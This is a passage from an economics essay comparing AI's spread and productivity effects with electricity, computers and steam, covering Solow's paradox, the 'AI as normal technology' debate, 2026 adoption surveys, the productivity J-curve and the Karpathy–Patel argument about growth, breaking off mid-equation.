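Electrification did not reliably produce a surge in productivity outside the United States. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared American manufacturing with that of Britain, France, Germany and Japan. These four countries electrified along similar paths, well behind the United States, but their productivity growth differed. It sped up in Britain and Japan between the wars. In France it was fast in the 1920s and stopped in the 1930s, while in Germany it was not significantly faster than before 1913.

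The same economists examined 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Those that increased their use of electricity per worker most tended to have faster growth in output per worker, but the correlation was only 0.22, so electricity accounted for about 5% of the variation. This is weaker evidence against David than it first appears, because electricity use does not show whether a firm had rearranged its machines, and five years in a slump is a short test of a process that supposedly takes decades. An earlier paper, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002), was more favourable to him. It found that faster growth went with electrification in every country studied except Germany.

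In the early 1920s, British factories used about as much electricity per worker as American factories had in 1907, yet British productivity growth was already picking up. Latecomers may have a shorter delay, perhaps because they can copy designs that others spent years working out. Electricity probably helped American manufacturing a great deal, but the American delay of about four decades is one country's experience and shouldn't be treated as a constant.

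### Solow's paradox

David told this history to explain a puzzle about computers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in *The New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Reed College, *Case of the Day*). American firms had been buying computers for decades, but output per hour had grown by only 1.1% a year since 1973, compared with 2.9% from 1948 to 1973 (Triplett 1998, *The Solow Productivity Paradox*). Total factor productivity growth had fallen from 1.9% to 0.2%.

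David replied that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. In 1990, he wrote, the first memory chips and microprocessors were as old as Edison's lamp and first power stations had been in 1900. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900, and electric motors made up less than 5% of mechanical drive in factories. Anyone who had judged electricity by that year's productivity figures would have badly underestimated it.

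Other economists had a simpler explanation, which was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. David cites estimates by Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national output and grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives their contribution to the growth of output:

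$$0.009 \times 17 + 0.007 \times 15 \approx 0.26 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

This fits David's account fairly well, since we would expect a technology's share to be small early in its spread. But neither explanation accounts for the slowdown itself, because a delay in the gains from computers could not have lowered productivity growth by almost two points. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown was a problem, "but not a computer problem".

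David thought the switch to computers could temporarily hold down productivity figures. When a firm pays to retrain staff and reorganise its work, national accounts record the cost but not the lasting value of what the firm has learned. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists now call the productivity J-curve.

In January 2000, David reported that output per hour had been growing at close to 2% a year again, but he did not declare the puzzle solved. Some of the improvement came from making computers, which were quickly getting better and cheaper, rather than from using them. The revival lasted longer than many economists expected. US output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and Pethokoukis says this boom made David look prescient.

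Growth then fell to roughly half that rate and stayed there until the pandemic, even though smartphones and fast internet spread to almost everyone. Manufacturing did better after electrification. Its output per hour was still growing by about 2% a year two decades after the surge of the 1920s. The comparison puts computers at a slight disadvantage, because growth is harder to speed up in the whole economy than in manufacturing. Still, Gordon's doubts about computers have so far proved more accurate than Jovanovic and Rousseau's optimism.

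### Triplett's objection and David's answer

Jack Triplett, a former chief economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, thought electricity was a poor guide to computing because their prices had behaved so differently. The price of computing power had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, and he saw nothing remotely similar in the early history of electricity.

Triplett argued that this led people to apply the two technologies to old and new uses in a different order. Mills beside rivers kept their water wheels for decades because direct water power was cheaper than hydroelectricity. Electricity at first spread mainly to new uses, such as factories far from any river. Computers became so cheap that they quickly replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters, and only then spread to new uses, many of which were worth less. As a student, Triplett had carried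 his punched cards to the computer centre and waited for the machine, but by 1998 he had a computer on his desk that sat idle until he needed it. If he was right, firms had already put computers to many of their most valuable uses, and there was less reason to expect a later surge in productivity growth.

In the 2000 paper, David first answered that computers had not spread faster than motors. From 1899 to 1914, the share of factory power supplied by motors driving tools and machines grew by 26.2% a year. From 1979 to 1997, computers' share of the services of all business equipment grew by 26.4% a year. However, the last five years of the computer figures are David's own projection, and he admits that such coincidences prove little about causes.

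David's answer about prices is also weak. He cites an estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, and compares it with a fall of 7% a year for electricity from 1899 to 1948. But 7% a year for 49 years is only a 35-fold fall, far less than Triplett's two-thousandfold. At what David considers the same stage of the technology, between 1892 and 1902, the price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year.

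His better argument is that the price of power did not determine how quickly factories changed, and Devine's evidence strongly supports it. Driving the machinery probably made up about 5% of production costs, so even free electricity would have saved only that much. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory, and cheaper power did little to make that easier. By the same reasoning, a two-thousandfold fall in the price of computing need not raise productivity quickly if most of the cost of using computers lies elsewhere. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times as much as buying it.

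David was more cautious than many of the people who cite him. He never claimed that computers were bound to produce a surge in productivity. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, describes such transitions as "contingent" and "path-dependent". They depend on what firms and governments decide to do along the way.

### What carries over to computers and AI

Some causes of the delay were specific to electricity. Multi-storey mills with heavy shafts last for generations, so owners had little reason to replace them, and small factories could not buy electricity until power stations and lines were built. Computers become obsolete in a few years, so firms soon have a reason to replace them. An office that starts using AI already has a building, a power supply and an internet connection.

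Old software is computing's closest equivalent to an old mill. David notes that many companies kept adding to programs on their mainframes, the large central computers of earlier decades, without rewriting them to take advantage of faster machines. Like a working factory, a working program was expensive to replace. Sumner's 11-day translation of Bun suggests that AI could reduce this particular cost, at least for programs with good tests.

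The need to reorganise work is the part of the electric motor's history most likely to apply to other technologies. In the 1990s, economists found that companies with more computers seemed to earn surprisingly high returns on them. Many of these companies had also spent heavily on training and reorganisation, and most of the apparent extra return disappeared once the economists accounted for that spending. This is what one would expect if computers, like motors, raised productivity more when companies reorganised work around them. It doesn't prove that reorganising caused the gains, since well-run companies may spend more on both computers and reorganisation.

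David compared the early personal computer to group drive. Companies often used the new machines as terminals for the mainframe, so they paid for both systems and changed little about how people worked. He expected more from hand-held devices, computer networks and working from home. All three have since become common, so the slow productivity growth after the mid-2000s is evidence against the idea that these changes would be enough.

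A technology that fits into an existing arrangement can pay off without a long period of redesign. When factories had earlier switched from water wheels to steam engines, they kept much the same shafts and layout. AI that drafts letters for a clerk may fit in the same way, but AI that could handle an insurance claim from beginning to end would require the insurer to decide again who checks the claim and who is responsible for mistakes.

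Economists have used electricity to explain computing for more than thirty years, so the two comparisons are partly compatible. Karpathy prefers the comparison with computing for what it implies about which tasks AI will take over, but computing was also slow to raise productivity growth. About 25 years passed between the first microprocessors and the productivity revival of the mid-1990s, compared with about 40 between Edison's first power stations and the surge in American factory productivity.

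## Is AI spreading faster than electricity and computers did?

AI reached more people in its first four years than electricity or the personal computer did in theirs, but most of them use it for only a small part of their work. The best-known argument that AI will change the economy slowly is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected its biggest effects to take decades.

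### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology to reject the idea of it as a superintelligence that people can't control. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they call electricity normal too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that a long causal chain separates better models from changes in society, and that benefits and harms arrive only when people put the models to use. Narayanan divides the chain into four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay.

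| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps people | A model that can do something may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
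| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

In law, for example, a model can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Someone has to turn the model into a research tool that doesn't invent cases, and lawyers have to learn when to trust it. Firms that charge by the hour may then need another way to charge, and courts may need rules about who is responsible for a mistake. A better model improves the research tool but does little to help firms change how they bill.

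Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the essay's claim that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change". The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads to improve them.

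Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if models keep improving quickly, and they expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. This makes the thesis hard to test with news about models, and they accept that many readers find it almost a tautology. The timing is the part that could turn out to be wrong. Someone could agree that there are four stages and still think AI will get through them in eight years.

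### Can AI avoid the old delays?

Anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free, whereas a factory owner in 1890 needed a generator or a power line before an electric motor was any use. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) provide evidence of how much this mattered in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request, using questions modelled on a government survey about computers that began in 1984. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, 34% of adults used generative AI outside work, but only 5% had used a computer at home three years after the launch of the IBM PC. Use at work was almost the same, at 27% for generative AI and 25% for computers.

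The researchers have since revised the AI figures upwards. Quality Digest gives 33% for AI use at work in August 2024, which puts AI ahead of the computer at work too, but by much less than at home. We would expect this if the main obstacle had been price for households and something else for employers.

AI can also do some of the work of adopting AI. Agents can install software such as OpenClaw. Claude translated Bun in 11 days and now writes most of Anthropic's code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, argues that such progress has already disproved the claim that AI products need large amounts of hand-written code. That seems right about code, but an AI company writing software is close to the easiest case, because its engineers know the tool and can test the results. Outside software, OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with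 farmers, which suggests that the models could not handle adoption there on their own.

Better models might also reduce how much an organisation has to change. Firms routinely hire people without reorganising, because new employees can learn how the firm works. An AI that could read old emails and ask colleagues sensible questions would require much less reorganisation than the electric motor did. How much a firm must change depends partly on what the technology can do unaided, so Narayanan and Kapoor's view that greater ability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion is too strong as a general rule.

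One of their own examples shows how quickly a barrier can fall. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, because users were slow to change their habits. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically, since users no longer had to switch models themselves.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also disputes the choice of precedents. It compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. The comparison is fair for the number of users, but American productivity grew slowly while smartphones spread to almost everyone, so it gives little reason to expect quick economic gains. The critique concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It mainly disagrees with them about how far AI will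 eventually change human life.

### Counting users

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which has the newest figures from the same survey, shows that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Bick and colleagues' historical data show that the internet took seven years to reach 60% and computers took 22 years to reach 70%. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* estimates that AI has spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones did in the 1990s, though people had to buy a television or a phone.

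According to the tracker, AI reached about 44% of employees at work in a third of the time that computers took. The launch dates behind such claims are debatable, but AI spread faster with any reasonable choice. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They count from the IBM PC in 1981, but three popular computers had gone on sale in 1977. OpenAI had also been selling access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, since 2020. Counting from 2020 would nearly double AI's time to about six years, but computers would still have taken more than ten.

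The exact share of workers is less certain. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that the tracker stood at 45.2% in May 2026, but by August it was 40.5%. The survey recruits from an online panel that is not a random sample of the population, so part of the fall may come from who happened to answer. The August figures alone are steadier and show moderate growth, from 33.3% in 2024 to 37.4% in 2025 and 40.5% in 2026.

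Other surveys report different levels of AI use. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which half used AI in their work. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in the same month, and the Social Science Research Council reports that 38% of the employed adults used chatbots for work. Chatbots are only one kind of AI, so the two results may not conflict. Gallup's 50% also includes people who rarely use AI. Only 28% of employees used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily.

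Counting firms gives much lower numbers than counting workers. Bick and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 5.4% of businesses used generative AI in February 2024, when a far larger share of workers already used it. A count of firms gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a bank. Employees also often start using a tool before their employer officially adopts it. Aaron Levie, who runs the online storage company Box, saw this in the early 2010s, when office workers frustrated with their firms' software signed up for Box on their own.

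### Counting hours

Narayanan and Kapoor objected mainly that the adoption figures ignore how much people use AI. Their essay cited an early estimate that people used AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives a higher range of 1% to 7% for late 2024, and the tracker gives 5.3% for August 2026. If the 40.5% of workers who use AI work average hours, that 5.3% amounts to about 13% of their working time, or roughly an hour a day.

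AI is clearly ahead of where electricity was at the same age, though the comparison is rough. In 1899, 17 years after Edison began selling power, electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. AI has reached a similar share of working hours in under four years. Both shares measure how much work a technology did, but a motor drove its machines entirely, while a person still does most of the work in an hour spent "using AI".

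The comparison with computers is much closer. The 1984 survey did not ask how long people used their computers. For computers to match AI's current 5.3% of work hours, the quarter of workers who had them would have had to use them for about 21% of their working time, or an hour and 40 minutes a day. That is easy to believe, because many of the early users were secretaries with word processors. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI is spreading through work more slowly than computers did, even though it has more users.

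| Measure | Generative AI | Earlier technology | Which was faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it | 60.8% in under 4 years | Internet: 60% in 7 years | AI |
| Use outside work | 34% after 2 years | Computers at home: 5% after 3 years | AI, by a wide margin |
| Workers who use it | 27% after 2 years, later revised to about 33% | Computers: 25% after 3 years | AI |
| Share of work that involves it | 5.3% of hours in under 4 years | Motors: under 5% of factory drive after 17 years | AI |
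| Share of work that involves it | 5.3% of hours in under 4 years | Computers: no survey of hours in 1984 | Unclear |

Agents have made hours a worse measure of how much work AI does. When Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude, they did far more work than his own hours would suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a related objection, that surveys of individuals miss the AI that companies build into their own systems. For both reasons, 5.3% is probably too low, though few workers yet use AI as Sumner does.

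AI use is uneven within occupations. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their ten most important tasks they did with AI's help. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI is used in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them by fewer than half of the workers. Clerical workers use it less than exposure scores predict. The researchers suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and face compliance and data-privacy rules, whereas people with more freedom in their jobs face fewer barriers and have more to gain.

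Secretaries were among the first to use computers, which their employers bought for them. AI has followed almost the reverse pattern, with managers and professionals often taking it up by themselves. Individuals can start using a tool faster than a company can buy one, but they have less power to change how the company works.

The best evidence for the normal-technology view is that the average user's time savings have changed little while models have become far more capable. In August 2026, workers reported savings equal to 2.1% of all working hours. Since 40.5% of workers used AI, that works out to about 5% of each user's time, or two hours in a 40-hour week. In late 2024, users had reported saving 5.4%, or about 4% using the revised count of users. Over roughly the same period, the length of software task that models could complete rose from under an hour to as much as 27 hours.

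Another possible explanation is that the newest users have less use for AI than the enthusiasts who came first, which would pull down the average. Another is that survey respondents have to estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and they have no good way to do that for work they would never have attempted without it.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of AI's benefits may not show up in official statistics. In an interview with Krugman (2025), *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Erik Brynjolfsson explains the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with fellow economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. National accounts would count a second factory as an investment, but not a redesign that raised the first factory's output by the same amount.

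Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in total. In the first year of using AI, ten of them stop their normal work to redesign how the firm handles orders. Recorded output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so labour productivity appears to fall by 10%. But the firm has also produced a new way of working. If we value that at the $1 million of output the firm gave up, total output was still $10 million and productivity did not change.

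In the second year, all 100 employees return to their normal work, and the new system helps them produce 5% more. Recorded output rises from $9 million to $10.5 million, so productivity appears to grow by almost 17%. It would grow by only 5% if the redesign were counted as output in the first year. Both the first-year slump and the second-year boom are therefore exaggerated in the statistics. On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like a J.

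The J-curve can explain weak productivity growth only while firms are increasing their investment in reorganising, which isn't counted as output. If ten employees in every hundred were always working on reorganisation, recorded output would be too low every year, but its growth rate would be about right.

The J-curve can also become an excuse for disappointing productivity statistics, since a technology that will raise productivity later and one that will never do much can both produce them at first. To tell the two apart, we need evidence that firms are redesigning their work. Much of the AI use in the surveys seems to consist of employees speeding up their existing tasks, which costs little and creates little hidden investment. So the J-curve probably explains only part of why AI's effect on measured productivity has been small.

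Brynjolfsson also notes that GDP leaves out most of the value of free services. A family that uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday may benefit a great deal without adding anything to GDP. He doesn't think this is the main explanation for slow productivity growth, since past statistics missed big improvements too, such as vaccines. He puts more weight on the time businesses take to reorganise. He co-founded a company that helps businesses reorganise, so he has a financial interest in that view.

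### Growth and productivity in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Axios, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. The economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months, which would amount to 4.3% if growth continued at that pace for a year.

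The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is faster growth than the 1.4% a year that Brynjolfsson gives for the period since about 2005, but it is at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were rapidly making the whole economy more productive, we would expect the growth rate to be rising.

Spending on AI can raise GDP before anyone uses the AI. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Some of the growth in 2026 came from building AI, and would have occurred even if AI turned out to be useless.

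The effect of using AI is harder to isolate, but the survey data allow a rough estimate. Bick and colleagues put their 2024 time savings, 1.4% of working hours, into a standard model of production and got a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. Acemoglu had estimated 0.7% from the tasks that AI could affect. Reported time savings rose from 1.4% to 2.1% of hours over about 1.9 years. Converting hours saved into productivity at the same ratio gives

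$$\frac{(2.1 - 1.4) \times (1.1 / 1.4)}{1.9} \approx 0.3 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

By this estimate, AI use would account for about a seventh of the 2.1% growth in output per hour. The true figure could easily be higher, because the calculation leaves out the extra computing equipment and most of what agents do unattended, or lower, because it assumes that workers turn all the time they save into more output. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may go home instead, which benefits them but does not add to GDP.

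*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, published by the St. Louis Fed (a regional branch of the US central bank), cautioned that the potential gains might not appear in productivity statistics immediately. By late 2025, according to Quality Digest, a newer analysis based on the bank's survey argued that they were starting to appear. An effect of 0.3 points would be very hard to confirm or rule out, because quarterly productivity growth often changes by more than that for unrelated reasons.

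Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that productivity growth in the 2020s would significantly exceed the Congressional Budget Office's projections. Even if Brynjolfsson wins, that won't establish how much of the growth came from AI.

### Forecasts that were too low

Slow progress in AI does not explain slow productivity gains. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were mostly underestimates as well.

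| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (Todd and most forecasters) | None yet | None yet |

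The forecast errors were largest for what AI could do. Todd did not expect models to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem like those that carry a Millennium Prize. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Todd thinks he was wrong partly because he assumed that the faster progress of 2024 might not last.

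Revenue also ran ahead of the superforecasters' predictions, but by months instead of decades, and Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Revenue is a useful measure because people tend to stop paying for things that don't help them. But if a few software companies spend heavily on agents, revenue can grow quickly while most people's work changes very little. Revenue of $100 billion a year is also still less than 0.1% of world output.

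Most forecasters were right about the economy as a whole. In 2025 Todd expected most of it to carry on "pretty much as normal for a while", and he finds that it has. People who badly underestimated the models still predicted their economic effects correctly, as we would expect if the models' abilities and their economic impact are only loosely connected in the first few years. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the stages, but it does not show that the last stage will take decades, because most people who expected a much faster change did not expect it by 2026 either.

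Todd's prediction that AI will help with 12% of work tasks by 2027, double the share at the end of 2025, is a better test of the pace. The tracker counts hours instead of tasks, but its figure fell from 6.3% in May 2026 to 5.3% in August, so there is no sign yet of a doubling.

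## Could AI raise economic growth as the Industrial Revolution did?

AI would probably have to do most of the work that people do, including physical work, to raise growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel challenged Karpathy's expectation that growth would stay near 2% a year. Patel argued that growth had risen tenfold once before, from about 0.2% to about 2% a year, and could do so again. The table shows how an economy that starts at a size of 100 would grow at each rate.

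| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | About 350 years | 102 | 115 |
| 2% | 35 years | 122 | 400 |
| 20% | Just under 4 years | 619 | About 35 million |

People would hardly notice growth of 0.2% a year in their lifetimes, while at 20% a year the economy would grow more in four years than it now does in a generation.

### The argument between Karpathy and Patel

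Karpathy said he had looked for AI's effect in the GDP figures, expecting to see growth accelerate, but couldn't find it. He couldn't find the effect of computers or mobile phones either. He explained that such technologies arrive gradually, so their effects are spread over many years of growth. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store, and phones took years to gain most of the uses they have now. He expects the same of AI because it is "still fundamentally a program". He also said that we are in an intelligence explosion, but he thinks it has been going on for centuries and that compilers and search engines were part of it.

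Patel pointed out that continuing the historical growth trend could mean two things, because the growth rate has risen over the past 10,000 years but has been roughly steady over the past two or three hundred. Karpathy expects the steady rate to continue, with AI helping to keep growth at 2%, as the internet did.

Patel replied that true AI would be different because it would be "labor itself", by which he meant a full replacement for a human worker, not today's coding tools. He said billions of these workers could invent products, start companies and work out for themselves how to fit into the economy, as skilled immigrants do. Karpathy answered that "computing was labor" too. Many jobs had disappeared when computers took over processing digital information, and growth had continued as before. He thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump that had no precedent. Patel said the Industrial Revolution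 was the precedent, but Karpathy was a bit suspicious of the economic records from before it. Karpathy was tentative about all of this and said he was willing to be convinced.

### Looking for computers in the growth figures

Karpathy is right that American growth has been steady. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a graph of average American income since 1870. A line rising 2% a year fits it well, except during the Great Depression and the recovery. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived during that time.

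Computers can contribute a lot to growth even when total growth is steady. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) presents estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the sources of growth in American output per hour. They counted computers, software and telecoms equipment separately from everything else.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
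|---|---|---|---|
| Firms installing computing equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More efficient production of that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing provided half of the growth in the first period and almost three-quarters in the last. The contribution of everything else hardly changed, so computing accounts for all of the speedup in the late 1990s. Crafts warns that these calculations don't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, since firms might have spent the money on other useful machines. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that computers had no visible effect.

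The long-run growth rate may have stayed near 2% because each new technology started raising growth as the gains from an older one faded. If so, AI would have a large effect even if it only kept growth at 2%. The rate also wouldn't be fixed, so a bigger technology, or several arriving together, could push growth above it.

### How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

Economic records from before the Industrial Revolution are poor, as Karpathy suspected, but we can still tell that growth was much slower. If British incomes had grown by 2% a year for the 300 years before 1760, incomes in 1460 would have been about 1/380 of those in 1760, which is too little to survive on.

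The newer estimates that Crafts uses show British total factor productivity growth rising much more gradually than older estimates did. In the newer estimates, growth averaged 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831 and 0.75% after that. The older ones had it jumping from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% between 1800 and 1830.

His figures also allow a rough check on Patel's tenfold jump. British GDP grew by 1.7% a year between 1780 and 1831, but much of that came from having more workers. Labour contributed 0.8 points of the growth. Crafts's equation calculates this contribution by multiplying labour growth by 0.6, so labour grew by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3% a year. Subtracting this from GDP growth leaves about 0.4% a year for output per worker.

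| | 1760–80 | 1780–1831 | 1831–73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Growth of labour | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.25% |
| Growth of output per worker | About 0% | 0.4% | 1.15% |

Growth in output per worker therefore took most of a century to rise from almost nothing to a little over 1%, and in these figures it never reached 2%. Patel's numbers are reasonable as a comparison between the distant past and modern America, but Britain did not experience a sudden jump from one to the other. Patel made a similar point himself when he said that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not have found one key invention that changed everything.

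### What steam added

Crafts used the same kind of accounting to measure steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker.

| Percentage points a year | Steam engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | None yet | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | None yet | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

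Part of each figure comes from having more engines, and the rest from cheaper power. For example, a horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, after adjusting for inflation. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1910, so cheaper power saved £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more power than water wheels, and steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and used a lot of coal. High-pressure engines used less than half as much, but textile mills couldn't run them profitably until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the peak of steam's impact about a hundred years after Watt's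 invention.

Even at that peak, steam added less to annual growth than computing did between 1974 and 1990, when Solow complained that he couldn't see computers in the productivity statistics. Crafts thought the real paradox might be that people had expected so much of computers. His method leaves out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories and cities that steam made possible. He thought these were negligible before 1850 but may have been considerable afterwards, so counting them could raise steam's estimated contribution only after that date.

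Comparing AI with steam is therefore very different from comparing it with the Industrial Revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) classes steam, electricity and computers as general-purpose technologies, and reserves "production revolution" for the much larger changes brought by farming and by industry as a whole. Patel's precedent is the Industrial Revolution as a whole, so steam's slow start doesn't refute him. But anyone who uses that precedent has to explain what besides steam made growth rise and stay high.

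### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, suggested that AI could bring a fourth industrial revolution if it made research and development more productive. He thought the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run even though productivity grew slowly at first. The later history of steam engines shows how this could work. After 1850 the theory of heat finally explained why high pressure saved coal, and engineers then put much more effort into raising the pressure.

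Baily, Byrne and two colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board and the Brookings Institution, developed a similar idea in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). They asked which of three older inventions generative AI most resembles.

The light bulb made work safer and easier in almost every building, but the gains stopped once every workplace had good lighting. If AI made offices 10% more productive and took ten years to spread, growth in those offices would be about one percentage point higher during those years. Growth would then return to its earlier rate, though people would remain richer than they would have been without AI.

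The dynamo also kept improving and led to other inventions, such as the redesigned factory. Each improvement and invention raised growth temporarily, and because these effects overlapped, growth stayed higher for longer. The microscope made research itself more efficient, so its benefits came through the discoveries that followed.

Baily and colleagues concluded that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They drew on patents, company earnings calls and the topics people asked AI about, and called the quantitative evidence "green shoots". At the time, 80% of respondents to a McKinsey survey saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their company's earnings. The economists also observed that past growth rates already include the gains from earlier information technology, including earlier kinds of AI, and that those gains are fading, which supports Karpathy's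 view. Generative AI would have to more than make up for that decline to raise growth.

Even if AI is like the microscope, it may not speed up growth. Computers have made research far more efficient in almost every science, yet growth is still around 2%. Discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so that better tools are needed just to maintain the pace. An AI that helps researchers could be one more such tool, but Patel's forecast depends on AI that can replace them.

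### When computing was labour

Karpathy's reply that computing was labour too is historically sound. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did sums, and machines took over their work. But those machines could do only the tasks that people could write down as rules, leaving everything else to people. The economist Chad Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Even if a computer does its part of a job almost instantly, the job still takes as long as the human part.

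This explains why growth stayed steady as computers took over so much work, and it shows when that precedent would stop applying. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies very gradually. He makes an exception for AI that "ultimately supplants human labor in most domains", for which he says the closest parallels would be the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming. Karpathy and Patel disagree less about history than about whether AI will replace human labor this widely. Karpathy expects AI that can do some things and fails at others, and his forecast of 2% growth is sensible for that kind of AI.

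Patel expects so much from AI that does meet the condition because it could produce new ideas, as people do. For most of history, he argues, a growing population produced more ideas, which raised output and sped up growth. Population growth in the richest countries has since stalled, but AI workers could restart the process because firms can build more of them.

Economists and forecasters have tried to find this pattern in very long-run data. A simple version says that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, *Y*:

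$$\text{growth rate} = a\,Y^{B}$$

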